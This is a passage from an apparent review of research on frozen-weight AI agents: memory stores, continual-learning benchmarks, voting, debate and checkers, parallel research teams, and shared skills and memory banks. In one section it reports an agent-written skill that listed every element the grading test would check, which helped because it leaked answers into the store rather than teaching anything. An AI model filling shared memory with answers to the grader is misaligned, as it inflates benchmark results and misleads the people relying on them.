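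Sometimes an agent has the right knowledge available but doesn't use it. By the fifteenth data set on the fictional disease, one agent had seen earlier studies that recorded family history, a protein ratio and cognitive test scores. The new study didn't record these, but the agent still had to estimate survival for groups defined by them. It decided that those definitions belonged to another study and didn't apply, so it gave all 28 of the groups it couldn't observe the same three survival rates. It scored 0.005, about what it would have scored by reporting the study's average for everyone.

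Better search wouldn't necessarily have helped this agent, because it had to recognise that old evidence mattered to the new question. *REM* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, draws on earlier research to argue similarly that stored experience rarely compounds in practice and that reuse doesn't fail at retrieval. Whether a past case helps depends on what the agent is doing when it receives the case. For example, a warning about a faulty test is useful when the agent is about to run that test, but may only distract it while it is still reading the code.

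Memory stores also tend to get worse as they grow. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites recent evidence that unlimited growth harms agents because errors spread through the store and contaminate later learning. Suppose an agent mistakenly records that prices in every table are in cents. It will then calculate average prices incorrectly, and if nobody corrects them, it may save them as facts that remain even after the original note is deleted.

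In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) say that existing memory agents have trouble transferring experience between environments and forget earlier tasks as experience accumulates. If an agent's weights are frozen, it must forget because the harness deleted or rewrote old lessons, or because newer ones crowded them out of the context. Their system groups records by underlying workflow and extracts skills from each group. They report that this reduces forgetting and improves transfer.

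Another way to prevent false generalisation is to make the agent state its assumptions again whenever the task changes. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows an agent that keeps all its knowledge in a folder while it plays games whose rules it has to discover. When the task changed, the agent wrote the rule out again and discarded the old script, which separated what was always true in the game from what had been true only of the last task.

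The only repair that worked was replacing a fixed value in a script with an argument the agent must supply. For the database agent, a script that always divides prices by 100 would become one that doesn't run until the agent specifies the unit, a safeguard that written notes lack.

### Newer models on the database questions

The systems in the June tests ran on models that developers have since replaced. In November 2026, Anthropic published scores for two newer models on the benchmark's database questions. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without it. If the maximum score is 1, as in the original benchmark, both models gained about 53% of the possible improvement over their scores without memory.

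The best system on these questions in June was the coding agent Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 0.551 with memory and 0.205 without. Its gain was 44%, so the newer models achieved a larger share of the possible improvement. But memory added only 0.183 points to Opus 5.5's score, compared with 0.346 for the older system, because Opus 5.5 already scored higher without memory than any of the June systems did with it. Most of the progress on this sequence therefore came from better models, which probably explore an unfamiliar database more efficiently and make fewer mistakes.

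Better models also seem to learn more effectively. Anthropic says its stronger models developed their own routine of reflecting on a failure, checking the explanation and then recording a rule. This routine would address the hasty conclusions about the bed frame. But IT之家 doesn't say how many runs Anthropic made, which harness it used, or whether the tables changed after question 20. If the tables stayed the same, the test would be easier for an agent with notes.

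The choice of the sequence of questions also matters, because most of them depend on the same table layout, which should make notes particularly useful. Anthropic's result is good evidence that current models can learn an unfamiliar database, although Anthropic was testing its own product. The result doesn't show whether these models would avoid the losses that the notepad caused in poker, where a good note has to include the conditions under which it holds.

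### A harder exam without a control

*Continual Learning Exam* is probably the largest test of agents that carry experience between tasks, and agents score low on it. Each of its 120 tasks is a sequence of five assignments from one job, and the agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes in newer versions, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks that design's security, and writes a list of known faults for customers. Each assignment after the first draws on findings from earlier ones.

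In one run, agents had a single attempt at each assignment. In another, agents that failed were told which broad category of requirements they had missed and could revise their work once. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 42.2% of the 600 levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second. Across all 17 systems, the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points.

No control run reset the harness before each task, so neither completion rate measures learning from earlier tasks. The 5.3 points don't isolate learning from feedback either, because the agents got a second attempt along with the feedback, and some second attempts would have succeeded without it.

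The scoring also makes the agents look weaker than they are. Levels that an agent never reaches count as failures, and an assignment counts as passed only if the work meets every requirement on its checklist, which has 27 items on average. In the run with revisions, Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 286 (76%) of the 378 levels it reached.

In the run with revisions, the median system passed 55% of the second levels it reached and 80% of the fifth levels it reached. This rise could occur without learning, because an agent reaches the fifth level only on tasks where it has passed the first four, and these are likely to be easier for it. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of passing each level, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The pass rate would rise from 60% at the first level to 75% at the second and 84% at the third, even if the agent learned nothing. *Continual Learning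 Exam* also warns against concluding from the rise that later assignments are easier.

The exam does allow a better test, because an agent can start in the middle of a ladder with all the files that the earlier levels would have produced. One could compare an agent that starts at level 3 with one that did levels 1 and 2 itself. If both had the same files and the experienced agent did better, the difference would come from its notes and skills.

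Even without such a test, the exam shows that the harness matters a great deal when the weights are fixed. With revisions allowed, the same six models completed an average of 28.2% of the levels in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in OpenClaw. However, the two harnesses differ in much more than memory, and Hermes-Agent used almost twice as many tokens.

### Practising on simpler tasks

A control is easier to arrange when practice and testing are separate. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents do household tasks in a simulator. At each step, the agent sees an image of the room and chooses an action from a list. Basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, take at least six steps. Advanced tasks, such as tidying a room, combine actions from several kinds of basic task and take at least twelve steps. In the tests, the agent may take up to three steps more than the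 minimum.

Agents first attempted 100 advanced tasks without practice. In two other conditions, they did two related basic tasks before each advanced one and kept either the full record of their practice or a short skill file they had written about it. The average success rate across four harnesses with two models each was 8% without practice, 35% with the full record and 30% with the skill file. All eight combinations improved, but the gain with the full record ranged from 5 to 41 percentage points.

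So experience can help with tasks harder than those that produced it. The benefit also held up on more complex tasks. On tasks with 50% more actions than the standard ones, one agent succeeded in 4% of cases without practice and 32% with the full record. Allowing more steps helped agents both with and without practice, but it didn't make up for the lack of practice.

Huang and colleagues tested two harnesses and found that a single practice task raised the success rate from 8–10% to 28–40%, but increasing the number to six brought no consistent further gain. They conclude that current agents can't extract enough new information from additional experience.

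Another possibility is that there was little more to learn. Each basic action in the simulator consists of three steps, such as walking to a cup, looking at it and picking it up. An agent could learn this routine from one example and apply it to every object in the house. The agents' choices fit this explanation, because practice mainly taught them to avoid actions that were impossible at that moment. If so, they were learning how the simulator works, and a seventh example would be no more useful than a second. Showing that agents can't benefit from long experience would require practice tasks that each teach something different.

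The transfer is also fairly narrow. The advanced tasks use the same simulator and actions as the practice tasks, which the researchers selected because they were related to each test. An agent in a real house would have to find the relevant experience among everything it had done there.

### Memory or more attempts?

An agent with memory spends computation on writing, sorting and reading its notes. It could spend the same computation on trying each task several times. Comparing it with a stateless agent that tries each task once doesn't show which use of computation is better, because the agent with memory may score higher only because it used more.

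Microsoft's *EvoLib* extracts skills and insights from a frozen model's past attempts, merges similar ones and gives more weight to those that prove useful. It doesn't need correct answers or outside feedback. Microsoft compared it at equal cost with other memory systems and with methods that use extra computation on each problem separately. The tests covered mathematics, programming and long tasks in an interactive environment. EvoLib did better over most of the range of costs, and its performance rose faster as the budget grew.

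*Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026), the paper behind the system, makes slightly weaker claims. EvoLib improved on ordinary sampling from the model by 11–20%, but its results were only "better or competitive" compared with the best method that uses more computation on each problem separately. Its clearest advantage was over other memory systems. On a set of planning problems, its success rate was 8% higher than that of one such system and 10% higher than that of another.

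Between 54% and 87% of EvoLib's model calls go into producing solutions, and the rest go into scoring attempts and maintaining the library. With a fixed number of calls, memory therefore has to improve each attempt enough to make up for having fewer attempts. Suppose an agent can make ten calls per problem, each fresh attempt has a 10% chance of success, and a test identifies any correct solution. Ten independent attempts solve the problem 65% of the time. If memory takes up four of the calls, each of the remaining six attempts needs a 16% chance of success to match that result.

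A useful lesson can easily raise the chance by that much. In the household simulator, one practice task roughly tripled the success rate. But when problems have nothing in common, lessons from one won't help with another, and an agent that uses four of every ten calls on its memory will solve only 47% of the problems.

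## When does a group of agents solve more than one agent?

A developer who wants more from a frozen model can run several copies of it on the same task. The copies might all attempt the task and vote on the answer, check one another's work, or divide the reading. If they keep nothing when the task ends, the group hasn't learned anything and will be no better at the next task, but it may still solve more tasks than a single agent can.

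A group can do better than one agent because it makes more attempts, checks them, has members with different information, or can fill several context windows at the same time. But one agent can also make several attempts and check each of them, so a fair test has to give it the same amount of computation as the group.

### Voting

Suppose five agents answer a yes/no question, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

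10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%.

If the agents share all their errors, they always give the same answer, and the vote is still right 60% of the time. If they share errors on half the questions and err independently on the rest, the vote is right about 64% of the time.

Copies of one model are likely to share many errors because they have the same weights. Mixing different models should help, but the evidence is weak. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) combined two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their errors overlapped less than those of a single model's copies, but the vote improved by only 0.3 percentage points. Adding a model that makes different errors may not help much if it makes too many of them.

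Voting selects the most common answer, even if it is wrong. If each of the five agents is right only 20% of the time on a yes/no question, the majority is right just 6% of the time. Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because the right answer can win without a majority. If no two wrong answers are the same, the vote is right whenever at least two of the five agents are, which happens 26% of the time.

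### Checking

With a perfect checker, only one attempt has to be correct. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The agents don't have to communicate, and one agent could make all five attempts.

Most checkers make mistakes. Suppose an agent is right on 20% of attempts, the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the harness submits the first answer the checker accepts. Each attempt then has an 18% chance of producing a right answer that is accepted and an 8% chance of producing a wrong one that is accepted. With up to five attempts, the harness submits a right answer 54% of the time. More attempts can't raise this above 69%, because only 18 of every 26 accepted answers are right. If the checker accepts half of all wrong answers, the ceiling is 31%.

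Checking is most useful when it is much easier than producing an answer. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, running a test suite is much easier than writing the software it tests. But a model that judges an answer about obscure facts may need the same knowledge it would have needed to answer the question.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) suggests how much a good checker could help. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,175 questions that each required linking four facts. It got 389 right as a single agent and 337 right as a team that divided each question into steps. At least one of the two was right on 461 questions, so a perfect checker choosing between their answers would have raised accuracy from the single agent's 33% to 39%, though this would require running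 both.

A model acting as the judge achieved less. In another of their designs, several workers answered independently and a judge picked the best answer. With a total of 1,000 reasoning tokens, this design averaged 33% across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 42% for a single agent. Part of the gap arose because each worker had only a fraction of the tokens. With 10,000 tokens, that limit mattered much less, but the design still only matched the single agent, at about 42%.

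### Debate

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own. The idea goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) by Du and colleagues, who reported that debate beat single-model methods on six kinds of task, including choosing chess moves. But beating a single agent doesn't show that the discussion helped, because a vote without discussion might have done as well.

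Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven test sets, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The researchers compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after several rounds of debate. Average accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Vote after two rounds of debate | Vote after five rounds |
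|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

The group did better than one agent, but discussion reduced that gain on average. Its effect varied by subject. With Qwen, two rounds of debate raised the score on common-sense questions from 83% to 86%. In arithmetic, they lowered it from 99% to 76%, below the 81% a single agent scored.

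Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model of how an agent's belief changes. Suppose the agent starts with six imaginary votes for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 60%. It then sees five answers, including its own, and counts each as one more vote. On average, three are right and two are wrong, which makes the count nine to six, still 60%. The belief rises to 73% if all five are right and falls to 47% if only one is, but such changes cancel out on average. This makes the belief a *martingale*, like the probabilities of the consistent reasoner who forecasts rain.

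The proof assumes that an agent's peers on average hold the same belief as the agent, and that each answer counts as one vote regardless of the argument given for it. The second assumption is more doubtful, because debate is supposed to help by letting sound arguments persuade more agents than faulty ones.

When agents adopt each other's answers, the group can become less accurate even if each agent's expected accuracy stays the same. The vote in the yes/no example gained eight points because the agents' errors were independent. If all five copy one agent's answer, chosen at random, each is still right 60% of the time, but the vote is also right only 60% of the time. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

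*PACE* also contains a model in which debate can improve accuracy. Let p be the share of agents who are right, a the chance that a round of debate corrects a wrong agent, and b the chance that it misleads a right one. One round then changes p by

(1 − p) · a − p · b,

which is positive only if p is below a/(a + b). If debate corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones, the threshold is 75%. Agents who start at 60% rise to 66%, while agents who start at 85% fall to 81%. So debate could help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, even when sound arguments are more persuasive. Real agents won't have constant rates, since an agent who disagrees with four others is more likely to give in than one who disagrees with a single peer.

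In Choi and colleagues' own experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round, as the martingale predicts.

They also tested what would happen if agents never abandoned a right answer. The harness checked every answer against the answer key and locked in the right ones, while agents with wrong answers kept trying. After five rounds, Qwen averaged 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary debate. This setup is equivalent to making many attempts with a perfect checker. The researchers then replaced the key with the majority's answer as a guide to which answers to keep. Two versions of this averaged 76% after two rounds, better than the 73% from ordinary debate but slightly below the 77% from voting before any debate. Often at least one agent had the right answer, but the group couldn't tell which answer was right.

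### Can discussion add information?

There is a more general argument that agents can't learn anything new about a question just by talking. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the agents have read, and M the messages they write on the basis of C. *Mutual information*, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By a theorem called the data processing inequality,

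I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

Tran and Kiela derive from this that an ideal single agent with all of C does at least as well as any team that has to decide from M. This holds because the single agent could write the same messages itself and then make the same decision.

The argument is correct about information, but it doesn't cover the work of drawing conclusions from that information. The number 8,051 completely determines its factors, so agents who know the number gain no information about the factors by discussing it. Still, one agent might try 83, a factor the others hadn't thought of. Real models don't see everything their context implies, and extra computation can bring out more of it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes the same point and concludes that the theorem can't settle whether debating or voting is the better use of a given number of tokens.

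The argument also doesn't apply when agents make new observations. An agent that runs a test or queries a database receives information that wasn't in C. The same is true when agents start with different evidence. Suppose three agents each hold a card marked 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum is odd. If every combination is equally likely, then after seeing one or two cards, odd and even are still equally likely, but all three cards determine the answer.

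Agents with different evidence still have to share it and use it well. *PACE* tests this with a task in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choose among four candidates. All five see four criteria that favour the wrong candidate. Another six criteria favour the right one, but each agent sees only two of them. The results on 200 such tasks were:

| Condition | Right choice |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the criteria | 92.5% |
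| Five agents in debate | 18.2% |
| Five agents voting without debate | 7.7% |
| Debate in which the messages come from other tasks | 24.8% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

The debate did better than the vote, but irrelevant messages helped even more, so the improvement isn't evidence that the agents combined what they knew. In just 6% of the tasks, every agent mentioned both of its private criteria. About 79% of first answers named the wrong candidate. When an agent and its four peers all named that candidate, the agent changed its answer only 4% of the time.

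A larger and more recent model might share its evidence much more reliably. But if all the evidence fits into one context, giving it to one agent removes the need to share it. The agent with all the criteria also used fewer tokens, 777 per task compared with about 23,600 for the debate.

### One agent and many at equal cost

A debate costs more than the number of agents suggests, because each of them also has to read the others' messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent answers the same tokens would buy. With K agents, T rounds including the first answers, and r for the share of a basic call's tokens that the agent writes itself, the number is

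k = K·T + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·r.

A three-round debate among five agents takes 15 calls. If r is 0.2, reading the messages costs as much as eight more answers, so the debate should be compared with a vote among 23 agents. If each agent is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, that vote would be right 84% of the time, compared with 68% for a vote among five.

*PACE* applies this idea to nine published studies. In 123 of the comparisons, a group beat a single agent that answered once, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the single agent could answer several times. Across all 474 comparisons with repeated answers or matched resources, groups scored 4.2 points lower on average and were ahead in 26%. We can't infer from this how often groups help in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one study supplied more than a third of the configurations.

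In the same paper's own test, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro for three rounds. They got 56.7% right and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers got 58.1% right with about 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error, but the vote clearly used fewer tokens. Voting on the debaters' first answers would have used 78% fewer tokens than the debate and lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.8 points, also within the margin of error.

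Tran and Kiela set a limit on the number of tokens for reasoning and compared one agent with five team designs. Their models were Qwen3 30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Average accuracy on two sets of questions that require linking several facts, in percent, was:

| Tokens for reasoning | One agent | Team working in steps | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
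| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent's average accuracy is three points higher than debate's, but at 5,000 or more the difference is under one point. The teams' lead at 100 tokens may come from how the researchers counted tokens. The limit covers reasoning but not final answers, so a team's members can do some of their reasoning in the answers they pass on.

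The agents also didn't have to use all the tokens the limit allowed. At a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 visible tokens per question as a single agent and 530 as a team working in steps, so the computation wasn't quite equal and the difference favoured the team. But on the harder set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored three to five points higher in debate than as an ordinary single agent at every limit. The margins of error are wide, but debate may help some models more than the averages suggest.

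The single agent lost its advantage when the text it had to read was badly damaged. With Qwen3 30B, the single agent was ahead when researchers replaced 30% of the text with random words, but the team working in steps was clearly ahead at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics didn't put the team ahead. Splitting a problem into steps therefore seems to help when a model can hardly tell good evidence from bad, but ordinary clutter may not make that hard enough for the team to do better.

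### Reading in parallel

All of those questions fit easily into one context window. A team should have a bigger advantage when the reading doesn't fit. Suppose an agent has to list the board members of 60 companies and reads 10,000 tokens about each. That is 600,000 tokens, three times what a window of 200,000 can hold. Six agents could each take ten companies, and if each returned a list of 1,000 tokens, a lead agent would have to read only 6,000.

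Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that works this way. A lead agent makes a plan, saves it outside its context, and starts other agents that search separately and send back their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 in the other roles, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test of research questions. One task was to identify the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

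The comparison didn't hold token use equal. Anthropic reports that its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses almost four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. It also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

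A single agent could go through the 60 companies one at a time, writing the names to a file and clearing its context after each. It might eventually find everything the team found. The clearest benefit of parallel reading is therefore speed, and Anthropic reports that running agents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. Newer models also have longer context windows, so the reading needs to be divided less often.

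The lead agent has to divide the work well. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 agents for simple questions. When the lead asked for research on the semiconductor shortage without further instructions, one agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The developers now have the lead give each agent a goal, a format for its answer, advice on sources and clear limits to its task. They consider most programming less suitable for teams because its parts depend on each other more than the parts of a research question do.

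### Which tasks suit a team?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of work, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In others, the members debated, and a third kind of team combined the two methods. In a fourth kind, the members worked separately and the harness simply joined their outputs. A single agent could take more steps than each team member, so that single agents and teams had the same maximum total.

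| Work | One agent | Best kind of team | Relative change, best team | Relative change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

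Financial analysis divides naturally among agents, since one can study a company's filings while another follows the news and a third examines its operations. Making a wall in Minecraft is harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. An agent must look up the recipe, then put the stones in place, then craft the wall. When the team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, it spent its effort on messages about a task that one agent could carry out alone.

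Teams without communication did worst on five of the six kinds of work, but we can infer little about voting from this because the harness joined their answers without comparing them. Having a lead agent check the work may limit the spread of errors. Kim and colleagues estimate from records of the agents' work that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a lead. These figures describe extra work caused by errors. The difference in results was much smaller, as teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

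The paper also proposes a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This makes sense because there is less left to gain, while the overhead of coordination remains. The rule made correct predictions for 15 of 16 combinations of model and kind of task in software repair and command-line work, although each combination had only 20 tasks.

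I would not put much weight on the exact number.

The rule comes from dividing one fitted coefficient by another, and the first is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The office tasks don't fit the rule, because the best teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. Only financial analysis shows a large gain, so the safest conclusion from the table is that teams help when the work divides into independent parts.

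The computation wasn't fully equal here either. Teams with a lead averaged 27.7 turns per task, while single agents averaged 7.2 and had about three times as much success per token.

Adding members makes coordination more expensive. Kim and colleagues fit the total number of turns for a team of n agents with

turns = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724.

This gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, so a team two thirds larger takes more than twice as many turns. The researchers conclude that with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little of it for reasoning. But when they tried teams of up to nine on web research, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a lead agent improved little beyond five. The best size evidently depends on the model and on how the team works.

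In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, but total token use kept rising as the team grew. For example, eight agents using 50,000 tokens each would use 400,000 in total, twice as many as a single agent that finished the same job with 200,000. Token use also doesn't measure whether the software worked.

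## Can one agent's experience make other agents better?

An agent that has found out what g2 means could save every other agent on the same database from having to work it out. If the weights are frozen, the discovery can reach the others in three ways. The agent can write a note in a memory store that they also read. It can pass on a skill, such as a script that checks the units of a price column before averaging it. Or the others can read its finished work, such as a query that gave a correct answer, and adapt it. All three put something the first agent produced into another agent's context. This can help with tasks that nobody has started yet, unlike a debate or a vote.

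Developers can already get memory stores that several agents share. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of current designs, lists such stores as one of the things developers call memory. It also mentions that LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, has stores that work across separate conversations. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, offers stores that several agents can share. Skills are shared even more widely. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million across public repositories, marketplaces and partner collections, though this total includes a skill twice if it appears in two of those sources.

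### What the receiver needs

The receiver needs an item that fits its task, it has to find that item, and it has to be able to use it.

SkillsBench shows how much a good skill can help agents, using 87 tasks from professional work and skills written by people. One task is to use river data to find which measuring stations are at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that gives the US Geological Survey's method and the exact function calls, they passed 68.5% of the time. Across all tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

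Most skills in circulation would help less than those in the benchmark. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and chose skills from the top quarter by quality. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 on a 12-point scale, while those in circulation average 6.2.

The benefit also depends on which model uses the skills. Gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, and the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least. But the second weakest, MiniMax M2.7, gained 16.8 points, so general ability explains only part of the difference. Providing too many skills seems to reduce the benefit. Gains were 18 or 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, but 10 points on tasks with four or more. On 13 tasks, skills lowered the pass rate, for instance when they included an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

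In SkillsBench, each task comes with its own few skills, and agents usually opened them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made the skills harder to find on 84 of these tasks. In one condition, the agent was told to load the right skills. In others, it had to decide for itself whether to load them, pick them out from irrelevant ones, or search for them in a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially even when the right skills were provided and the agent didn't have to search. The model Kimi loaded skills in 86% of runs without being told to, but this did not lead to better results.

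### Can agents write skills for other agents?

Li and colleagues also had agents write the skills. One session wrote them, and a fresh session of the same model then tried to solve the task using them. The results were worse than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This result is weak evidence against sharing, because the agents had little experience to share. They were told to write a skill without solving the task, so their skills were guesses about what would help. In *Memento-Skills*, by contrast, the agent rewrote its skills after seeing which ones failed, and it improved. The size of the loss also depends on the set-up. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, reports results from an earlier version of SkillsBench, in which skills written by agents lowered the pass rate by an average of only 1.3 points across seven combinations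 of agent and model.

Li and colleagues read some of the sessions to find out what had gone wrong. In 10 of 12 sessions with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never opened the skills. In one Claude Code session meant for both writing skills and solving the task, the agent used the whole session for writing. It produced a correct solution along the way but left it in a temporary folder because it had instructions not to solve the task.

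The clearest success came from an item that listed the faulty components by name and every element the test would check. The agent had written it inside the environment where the task was graded. An item like this helps a great deal on one task but hardly at all on the next, so a large gain from shared experience may only mean that the store contains answers rather than skills.

### One bank for several agents

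*INMS* (Gao and Zhang, 2024, revised 2026) describes an early memory store shared between agents. The agents wrote poems, solved riddles and made plans. A language model scored each request together with its answer, and only pairs that scored at least about 81 out of 100 entered the store. As the store grew, the system retrained its retrieval model, but the agents' own weights did not change.

When GPT-4o had three retrieved pairs in its context, its limericks' scores for similarity to reference texts rose from 0.52 to 0.93, while its sonnets' scores rose only from 0.52 to 0.54. The model probably learned from the examples what kind of limerick the reference texts contained, which is useful but modest. Separate pools for poems, puzzles and plans worked better than one pool for everything, so adding more agents to a store can also add clutter.

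*EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate bank for tasks with images, such as extracting the contents of documents, writing the code behind a chart and finding a route on a transit map. The bank is a tree whose leaves each hold a lesson from one question, with advice, when it applies and sometimes a crop of the image. The branches hold summaries of related lessons, and a summary with enough support can become a general rule. For a new question, the system searches for candidates and then picks rules, a single past case, or nothing.

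Two models with 2 billion parameters each manage the memory bank. One revises the advice and decides when to show an image detail, and the other files, merges and retrieves lessons. Zeng and colleagues trained the first on about 25,000 examples and the second on about 6,500. The models that answer the questions stayed frozen, so the agents learned without retraining, but they relied on these two trained models to run their memory.

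The tests combined two harnesses, Codex and DeepSeek-Harness, with two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-31B. Each combination built a bank from 1,000 questions. It then made one attempt at each of 4,538 other questions from the same eleven benchmarks, while the bank stayed fixed. In a second test, two of the combinations borrowed the bank that Codex had built with Qwen. The averages of the published scores, in percent, are:

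| Harness and model | No memory | Own bank | Borrowed bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Qwen | 49.3 | 54.3 | – |
| Codex, Gemma | 44.0 | 48.2 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-Harness, Qwen | 50.4 | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-Harness, Gemma | 34.9 | 36.6 | – |

An agent's own bank therefore added 1.7 to 4.9 points. Almost half of the 4.9-point gain comes from one set of maths problems with pictures, where the score rose from 20.4% to 45.2%.

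A bank of lessons borrowed from another agent worked about as well as one the agent had built itself. For DeepSeek-Harness, the borrowed bank worked slightly better, almost entirely because of ParseBench, a test of extracting the contents of documents. Codex was already better at this task, and its lessons evidently helped DeepSeek-Harness. An existing bank also helped a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which gained 1.7 to 6.0 points on four benchmarks. These gains are all on new questions of familiar kinds, because the lessons and the test questions come from the same benchmarks.

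Zeng and colleagues then tested whether a second agent's experience could improve a bank for the agent that built it. One harness built a bank from 1,000 questions, and the other used that bank and extended it with 1,000 more. The first harness then used the extended bank, and its average rose by 2.1 points when it was Codex and 3.2 points when it was DeepSeek-Harness.

This is the most direct test of collective learning among these experiments, but it lacks an important control. The extended bank draws on twice as many questions, and nobody tested whether the first harness would have improved as much by working through the second thousand itself. The gain may come entirely from more experience, regardless of which agent it came from.

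For Codex, 60% of the gain also came from one benchmark, MP-DocVQA, which asks questions about long documents. Codex's score there rose from 66.1% to 80.3%, but it had scored 79.5% without any memory, so the new lessons mostly reversed a drop caused by the first memory bank. The average gain on the other ten benchmarks was just under one point.

*Agent KB* (2025) is an earlier shared store for agents with different harnesses. In the EpiCon comparison, agents that used it scored 0.5 to 3.6 points lower on average than agents without memory, in all four combinations. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, so it isn't a fair verdict on *Agent KB*, but it does show that pooling experience doesn't help automatically. *Agent KB* itself describes the theory of transfer between agents as underdeveloped.

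### Do lessons carry over between models?

The experiments show that a model can learn from a weaker model as well as from a stronger one, and in some of them the weaker model's lessons helped more.

In their banking experiment, Tablan and colleagues also gave Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each other's finished memory stores. Mistral Large rose from 6.4% without memory to 28.9%, well above what it had reached with its own store. Sonnet rose from 24.8% to 31.4%, although the lessons came from a much weaker model. Sonnet's store covered 49 tasks that Mistral Large had never solved alone, while Mistral's covered only 7 that Sonnet had never solved. How much a model gains depends on which lessons are new to it, and even a weak model's store may contain some. But both models were tested on the same 97 tasks that the lessons came from, so the experiment shows that lessons transfer between models,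 not that they transfer to new tasks.

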